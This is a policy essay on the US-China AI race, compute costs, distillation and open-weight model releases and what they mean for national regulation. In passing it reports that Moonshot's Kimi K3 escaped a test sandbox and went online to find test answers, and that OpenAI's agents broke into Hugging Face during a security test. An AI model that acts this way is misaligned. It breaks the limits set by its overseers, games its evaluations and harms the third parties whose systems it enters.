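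Later models differ on how much fear of disaster restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early when the winner gains a large advantage, "as if the risk were not there", however large the catastrophe could be. Waiting protects a country less than one might think, because its rival could still cause a catastrophe that harms both. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is in a country's interest at all, since people may overestimate the prize and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. These disputes are mostly about what winning would be worth and how likely a disaster is, which mathematics can't settle.

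### What governments and companies did

American officials often cite the AI race as a reason to avoid rules. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, even though that version disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Around the same time, Sacks wrote that winning the AI race required clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

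Chatham House reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and that lobbying apparently cut this to 30.

It's hard to say how much of this was about China. An official who dislikes regulation for other reasons may mention China because it is a persuasive argument in Washington. The companies would also have wanted a shorter review even without Chinese competitors, since they lose sales with every week of delay and their American rivals benefit.

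Beijing explains its decisions less openly than Washington does. China's cabinet, the State Council, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan without giving a reason. In 2026 China and the other G20 members endorsed a non-binding American framework that favours light regulation and advises against creating new regulatory agencies. If China had been about to regulate frontier AI strictly, it would have had some reason to object.

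Washington also tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, with a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. In the race model, such a rule can increase the American lead, which lets the leader be more careful, but it can also increase enmity, which makes the leader less careful. If both grew by half, the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Supporters of chip controls have to assume that the lead will grow faster than enmity, and that the leader will use the extra time for safety.

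The June directive against Anthropic, however, shows that competition with China doesn't always prevent strong action. An administration that had just refused to license AI models disabled two of the best American ones for more than two weeks. But the directive targeted foreigners' access to the models, and rivalry was probably part of the motive. A government can be very strict about who uses a model abroad and still do little about a model that its developer can't control.

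The clearest recent case of a leading developer slowing itself down came without a government order. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

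The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay itself. The estimate is discouraging for anyone who hopes responsible companies will slow the race on their own, although Anthropic may also benefit from the delay if it uses the time to improve its security.

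The delay is also limited evidence about what governments would do, because Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to restart. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Chinese companies. An American regulator could have imposed the same six-week delay on all of its American competitors, which would have removed their part of the competitive pressure on Anthropic, but it could not have imposed the delay on Moonshot or Alibaba in China.

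### How much a safety rule costs

If safety rules slow developers down very little, most of the race argument fails, because a government could regulate its developers and still win. The AI Futures Project's estimate supports this reply. It estimates that a six-week delay at one leading company would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If so, a similar pause can't help a rival much either.

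How much a developer loses depends on what the rule restricts, though. Chatham House points out that controls just before release do not slow frontier development. The developer can go on using the finished model for research and to help build the next one while the regulator examines it. In our hypothetical hospital case, the developer would have lost two months of sales to the American regulator's 60-day delay, but very little technical progress.

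For the same reason, release rules are easy for a government to accept but don't address some dangers. They can protect hospitals from criminals who want to use a model, but they can't stop the model from escaping its developer's control during training or a spy from stealing it before release. A rule that could prevent either would have to apply earlier, when it would slow development more, and a government that fears its rival will be most reluctant to adopt it.

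A badly designed release rule can also be disruptive. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow flaw like the one in Fable's safeguards, they would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. Strong rules with a clear test for danger should disrupt developers less than unpredictable orders, because developers can prepare for the test while training the model.

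Defenders of national control can also reply, as Sheehan does, that each country will reduce the risks for the sake of its own security. An AI system that escaped human control in California or Hangzhou could do great damage there before it harmed anyone abroad. The Chinese Communist Party, which worries about any power it doesn't control, might take this danger especially seriously.

This reply is strongest for disasters that an official expects to happen at home and soon. An official may risk a disaster that seems remote if a rival seems close. The reply is weaker still for harm that falls mostly on other countries, because each government has reason to ignore such harm even if it has no rival.

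Defenders can add that a supranational regulator would not remove the rivalry, because the United States and China would still want to win and would bring their quarrel into the new organisation. In the race model, creating a regulator changes neither μ nor the enmity. It would help only if it could make both countries adopt more safety than they would choose alone, and it could do that only as far as they were willing to obey. This is a good objection to a regulator that only issues orders, but it doesn't apply to one that gives each country better reason to believe the other is holding back.

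### Showing restraint to a rival

In the two-country example, an American law reduced the chance of disaster to 12 percent if China believed in it, but only to 44 percent if China didn't. The American developers behaved the same way in both cases. The risk differed because verification gave China a reason to be more careful too.

China would need to know that American developers were following the rules, but not how capable their models were. In the race model, it is knowledge of rivals' capabilities that increases the danger. An inspector could confirm that a developer had completed the required tests, corrected the faults and waited the full 60 days, while keeping the test results secret. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre, for example, learns roughly how large the next model could be. But each government can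 already test the other's public models and photograph its data centres from space, so much of the safety that comes from not knowing a rival's capabilities has already been lost.

Chinese officials would currently find it hard to trust American rules, because the benchmark for covered models is classified and the framework behind the June order is confidential. If an American developer held a dangerous model back under that framework, Chinese officials might never find out, and the United States would accept the disadvantages of restraint without getting the benefit. China's registration lists are public, but they show which services the CAC has registered and reveal little about tests for dangerous abilities. Both governments could improve on this by publishing more of their rules, even without admitting foreign inspectors.

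Intelligence services already do some of the checking. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors could confirm that internal tests took place, but they will work for the companies they audit, so Beijing would have little reason to trust their reports. American and Chinese officials could accredit the same auditing firms, or send mixed teams to sites in both countries.

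A government institute from a third country is another possibility. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so there is a precedent for a foreign government's experts examining an American frontier model. China would probably see Britain as too close to Washington. Singapore might be more acceptable because it has good relations with both governments. It also has an AI safety institute, though the institute would need far more staff and a promise of access from both sides. An international inspectorate could do the same work with experts from many countries, but the risk of leaks would be greater.

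The checks might not have to be very good. When both countries have promised total safety in the two-country example, China can raise its expected value from 0.50 to 0.54 by secretly lowering its safety to 0.82. If inspectors catch it in time and the two countries go back to racing, its expected value falls to 0.25. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above about 15 percent. The true threshold could be far higher, because a country that thought the prize was enormous, or expected to finish before anyone caught it, would accept a greater risk. McBride and Thierer objected that verification would need deep access to models, data and code, but inspectors could work with much less if a moderate chance of exposure is enough to keep both countries honest.

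## How frontier capabilities reach other countries

An American and a Chinese regulator could today reach nearly every frontier developer. They would make a supranational regulator unnecessary only if this stays true for as long as advanced AI is dangerous. If a company in France or South Korea can build in 2030 what only American and Chinese companies can build in 2026, the two regulators will have had four years in which they could control those capabilities. After that, safety will also depend on other governments.

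Developers elsewhere have several ways to catch up. Better training methods let them reach a given ability with less computing power. Chips get cheaper, and their makers sell more of them in more places. Researchers publish their ideas or take them to a new employer. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

### The falling cost of a given ability

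Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold a year, a rate based on models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but the three families of Meta's Llama models behind that estimate gave a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The paper used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then compared models within each Llama family, where the method and data stay the same and only the compute changes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. It attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better algorithms.

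Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table below converts that into the number of H100 chips needed for a 90-day run, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (about 40 percent of its rated speed). Purchase costs use Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per chip. The last column assumes rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| | FLOP needed | H100s for 90 days | Cost to buy them | Cost to rent them |
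|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | $140 million |
| Threefold a year, after two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $110 million | $15 million |
| Threefold a year, after four years | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Sixfold a year, after two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | $28 million | $4 million |
| Sixfold a year, after four years | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 | $800,000 | $100,000 |

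Few organisations can spend a billion dollars on chips for one model, but many start-ups could raise $12 million, and a criminal gang could get $100,000.

These figures use 2025 chip prices, but chips are improving too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, that would cut the purchase costs by another factor of four, to about $3 million at the threefold rate and $200,000 at the sixfold rate. Costs have already fallen in a similar way for simpler systems. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

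Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If third countries keep their share of roughly 18 percent while the computing power needed to train such a model falls by a factor of three a year, the number of such models they could train on newly bought chips will grow by a factor of about 7.5 a year.

Export limits could slow this, though they would have to be very tight. In early 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met security requirements (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, would still have left each country enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

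The table covers only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data, electricity and many experiments, although a follower can skip some experiments because the leader has shown the goal is reachable. Averages may also overstate how much small developers gain from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help most in very large runs. In his invented example, one method improves efficiency by a tenth at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. The bottom row of the table, where someone needs only 25 chips, is therefore the least certain.

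Other evidence suggests that followers improve faster than either rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only catch-up progress, measuring how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the scores are averaged. The post forecasts a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. At twentyfold a year, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 2.5 × 10^23 in two years, or about 80 chips.

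In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Newer models also do more computing when they answer a question, so training compute understates the total compute they use. The same reader still thought threefold was too low a rate for catching up. Prices give some support to the lower rates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute only about threefold of that to better algorithms.

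### Frontier models below the threshold

Most of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about compute, because the leading companies usually keep the real figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent progress, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

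The disclosure worried people who want to control AI through compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed international agreements, since a smaller training run is easier to hide. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more compute, since the disclosure said only "most". For example, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

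A developer could reach the frontier without California's law applying to it if all its models stayed just below the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

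That change would not last long. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in 25 months, and at the sixfold rate in 15 months. Regulators could avoid repeated changes by measuring what a model can do instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would not loosen as methods improved. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code. A foreign regulator would also have to get the measurement from the developer, whereas it can estimate a data centre's size from a satellite image.

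Caputo warned in early 2025 that if larger training runs stopped being the main source of progress, rules based on compute would miss important models and many more companies would reach the frontier. The first prediction is coming true, but so far the second is not. In October 2026, the top five models in the ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

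### Papers, people and other companies' answers

A single published idea can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at a threefold reduction per year.

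Leading companies now publish much less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that improvements in efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies. In 2023, for example, three researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to found Mistral, the leading French developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A national regulator can inspect the companies that employ them, but a democratic government would find it hard to stop them from moving abroad.

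Through distillation, a developer can copy capabilities from a stronger model without the papers or the people behind it. The developer sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for much of the expensive work. Distillation helps a developer get close to the stronger model more than it helps the developer surpass it.

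On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and both sides have an interest in their version.

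Strong national control could probably limit distillation more than any other route. A regulator could require developers to identify their large customers and close accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These measures would slow distillation but not end it, because a determined company could spread its questions over thousands of accounts. They also wouldn't prevent distillation of a model whose weights are public, because anyone can question their own copy.

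### Who comes third

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a halt in both countries to last only a couple of years. They base both figures on charts of AI trends by country that Artificial Analysis published in 2025. The company combines many tests into one index, so the estimates presumably reflect how long followers had taken to match the leaders' earlier scores.

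France now ranks third among countries. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in early October. It scored 38 on the index, behind models from four Chinese companies.

Later that month, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, and 60 percent of it now uses private questions or hidden answers. On the new version, the best American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, a gap of 12 points compared with 3 on the old version. Mistral Large 4 fell from 38 to 25, while Opus 5.5's score stayed the same, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). France's distance from the leader therefore grew from 20 points to 33, although neither model had changed.

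One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to questions they have never seen. If followers do this more than leaders, the older scores made them look closer than they were. MIRI's estimates of the two lags and of how fast followers catch up all use the company's older results. The true lags may therefore be longer than six months and two years, although a gap in points can't be converted precisely into months.

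There are enough chips in third countries for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a shortage of chips is not the main thing holding those countries back. Such a run needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 alone has more than a million, so the 18 percent of the world's total located in third countries must be well over 180,000. But those chips belong to many owners, some of them American, and few developers outside the United States and China have both the money and the experience to use so many at once. Some developers in third countries are good at working with less compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a small South Korean model, was among those that set the record for low training compute at one of the levels in MIRI's data.

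The lags also come from a period when everyone was racing, and a halt would change the conditions. If American and Chinese companies stopped frontier work, many of their researchers would look for jobs elsewhere, investors would look for other companies to fund, and Nvidia would have more chips to sell abroad. All of this would help Mistral catch up sooner. Going beyond the point where the leaders had stopped would be harder, because Mistral would have nobody to copy. Training might also get cheaper more slowly, since much of the research that lowers its cost happens in the two countries.

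Strong regulation need not mean a halt, however. If American and Chinese developers keep advancing under supervision, they may stay ahead of France indefinitely.

### The leaders' head start

Pilz and colleagues use this last possibility to make the best reply to the table of falling costs. They argue that greater efficiency has both an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the money it already spends. Ho and colleagues' figures give an idea of the size of the performance effect. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and better algorithms would add about 0.3 a year even if nobody used more compute.

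In their example, three kinds of developer each spend a fixed amount while efficiency improves:

1. At first, nobody can build a model with a certain dangerous ability, "Capability X".
2. The largest developer reaches it.
3. A medium-sized company reaches it, by which time the largest developer's models are much stronger.
4. Even an individual can afford to train such a model, but both companies are further ahead still.

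The leading developers encounter each new danger first, and their lead is growing because they increase their spending faster than others do. If governments require them to test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, everyone else has some time to prepare before those abilities spread.

The wait depends on the next developer's compute. A company with 1,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and a model that takes 10^26 FLOP needs 32 times as much. The company would have to wait 3.2 years at the threefold rate, 1.9 years at the sixfold rate and 1.2 years at MIRI's twentyfold rate. With 100 chips, the waits would be about 5.3, 3.2 and 1.9 years. Each wait is the logarithm of the shortfall divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement.

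The leading developers' head start helps the case for national control, because two regulators could supervise them while nobody else has the dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". But stricter regulation may shorten that time. Pilz and colleagues accept that the lead could narrow if leading developers put safety before new capabilities. Limits on training would shorten the lead more than delays before release would.

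A few dangerous abilities might never give the leaders a head start. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, an amount of computation a single H100 could do in three days. They worry that similar biological tools could help people design weapons, and a regulator that watched only the largest developers would not see anyone training such a tool.

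### The frontier or a fixed level

Whether a head start is enough depends on the kind of danger. Some attacks succeed only against weaker defences, so the danger depends on the gap between the attacker's model and the defender's. In the hypothetical hospital case, a model was dangerous because it could break into a patient-records program that nobody had repaired. If hospitals use the strongest models to find and repair their flaws first, a French model that reaches the same ability two years later will have far fewer flaws to exploit.

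A hospital in Brazil benefits from stronger models only if it can use them or receive the resulting repairs. After the June order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, other countries can't assume that the leading countries will share their defences.

Other abilities are dangerous at a fixed level, however capable other models are. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be as dangerous in 2030, when stronger models existed, as in 2026. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. An AI system that escapes human control may be another example, because if developers can't reliably control models above a certain level, they can't rely on stronger ones for protection either.

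American and Chinese control could be enough for many years against dangers that depend on the gap between the leading countries and the rest, as long as the two countries stay ahead and share their defences. If a danger instead appears once AI reaches a fixed level of capability, their control delays it until someone else reaches that level, which could take from about a year to more than five. Governments can use the time to restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. If that isn't enough, Pilz and colleagues think a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that complete control might be impossible even then.

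A country that gains frontier developers can regulate them itself, so the spread of capabilities does not by itself make a supranational regulator necessary. Mistral is already subject to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Supporters of national control could revise their claim to require strong regulation in every country with a frontier developer.

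The revised claim would be more plausible but much more demanding. It would depend on more than two governments, and a single country with weak rules could undo the work of the rest. Somebody would also have to notice when another country acquired frontier capabilities, and a government that wanted its own frontier industry would have good reason to report this late.

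## What released model weights do to national control

Even with better methods, cheaper chips and distillation, a follower has to train a model. It can skip that step when a developer publishes the weights of a finished one. A company with 1,000 H100s might have to wait a year or more before it can train a model that matches the frontier, but both the company and a criminal gang can download an open-weight model the day it is released.

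### What a regulator loses

Before a model's weights are published, a host government with strong powers can demand tests, order changes or forbid publication. It keeps most of those powers after release if the model is closed, because the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents and users reach it over the internet. The developer can still watch for misuse, ban customers, strengthen safeguards or switch the model off. If the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been public in June, the Commerce Department's letter would not have affected copies people already had.

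The developer of an open model permanently gives up several powers, including monitoring, control over who uses the model and the option of withdrawing it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can also undo the developer's safeguards. In Leveson's terms, a controller loses its way of acting on the model and its feedback about the model at once. A developer in Beijing will not normally learn that someone abroad is using its model against a hospital, so it has nothing to report to its regulator.

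Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in late July 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and going online to find the test answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot could have withdrawn a closed model while it looked for the cause, but by then anyone who wanted K3 could have had a copy.

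Some control remains after weights are released. Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports, which may deter a company with lawyers but not a criminal gang. The size of the best open models is probably a bigger obstacle. Moonshot AI's download page for K3's successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost $70 an hour. That price would stop few criminals, but a government could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Such checks would help only for a while, because models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's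 *Open-weight models*.

### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. It was still the best open model, with a score of 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

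Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index, which combines many tests. In May, it put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch and AISI also measure hacking ability separately.

| | Published | Ability | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
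| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

The rows don't form a trend because the tests and methods differ. A like-for-like comparison by AISI found that the hacking gap was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. But AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, since AISI made no special effort to maximize their performance.

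None of these measures includes models that companies have kept private, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. If so, more time passes than the table suggests between a dangerous ability first appearing in a laboratory and becoming freely available to everyone. The extra time helps a host government that knows about the private model, but not a hospital that first hears of the ability when a company announces it.

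Even a steady lag only delays a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. If open models always stay five months behind, a stranger can use one in June to do anything the best closed model could do in January, with no developer watching. In the hypothetical hospital case, American repairs needed 60 days, so a lag of 64 days would have left four days to spare, provided the hospitals started at once.

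### The trimmed model

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

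Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the published version solved 81 percent, and the older K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this frank and unusual for a model launch, but warns that a launch post is not a technical report.

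DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The untrimmed Kimi would have beaten that score and the trimmed one did not, so by this measure Moonshot kept to its aim. But the aim ties Moonshot's limit to what its competitors have already released. If the least careful developer releases something more dangerous, the rule allows every company that follows it to do the same. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American developer Thinking Machines, says it is important, but not sufficient, that a new model be no more dangerous than existing ones.

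A later result suggests that the cuts were too small even for Moonshot's purpose. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Both results can be right because Moonshot's in-house test and AISI's networks measure different things, though AISI, unlike Moonshot, has no product to sell.

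Moonshot alone seems to have decided how much to remove. No public evidence shows that a Chinese official ordered the cuts or approved the 81 percent. China's interim measures of 2023 set no limit on hacking ability. In October, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that look for software flaws. But the draft came out only about a week before the model, so Moonshot must have filtered its training data before then, though it may have known what was coming.

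Foreign governments can test such a model but can't stop its developer from publishing the weights. Britain and the United States tested the older K3 together in July, after Moonshot had put it online and before the date it had set for publishing the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That gave them at most eleven days. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned their own hospitals and asked Moonshot or Beijing to delay publication.

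The people most at risk from a released model may live outside both the United States and China. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser before the repairs had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has about 200 million users worldwide. A user in Brazil, for example, has no say over the American organisation that makes the browser or the Chinese company that made the model.

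Z.ai also showed less caution than Moonshot. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the paper, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for hacking in October. One Chinese company's restraint evidently doesn't bind another, so strong national regulation would have to bind them all.

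### What the two governments allow

Chinese officials have encouraged open releases. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* celebrated the release of Kimi K3. The draft export controls suggest more caution, citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. It is unclear whether putting weights online for anyone to download would count as an export. If it did, the Chinese government would have a legal basis for stopping a release because of what the model can do.

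American policy is also permissive, but for different reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). American companies are also publishing strong open models again. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American one, on 1 December.

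Rules based on training compute would miss many open models. Epoch AI estimates that several leading ones from 2025 and early 2026, including one each from Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI, each used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. California's threshold is about twenty times higher, and the European Union's is about twice as high. The newest open models may have used far more compute.

The United States controls some closed models more tightly than open ones of similar ability. In June it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, the same month Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that governments were restricting defenders' access to a closely watched model just as attackers got a nearly comparable one that nobody watches. He expects an underground trade in running open models for criminals. Risky Business' *Open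 weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

Control over closed models still has some use despite Saxe's complaint. AISI treats the months before an open model catches up as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and repair flaws. But the delay doesn't help defenders who can't get that access.

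### Why other countries want open models

A government outside the two host countries may see the same permanence as an advantage. The American order that took Fable 5 away from European users could not have taken away an open model. AISI also points out that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. These are practical reasons for a Brazilian hospital with confidential patient records to prefer an open model.

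Mozilla gives examples of open AI projects far from the frontier. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model together with its data and training code. None of these projects needs a model that can break into a computer network, so a rule aimed at the most dangerous releases could leave them unrestricted.

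People disagree about whether the strongest open models help defenders more than attackers. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks similar systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

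Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, has become less certain about their cyber risks. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that people had also feared GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he called it a blessing that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce an ability. Most measured lags are now shorter than that. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He also described the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The wave is weak evidence against open models in particular, because closed models find flaws too.

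### Who could stop the next release

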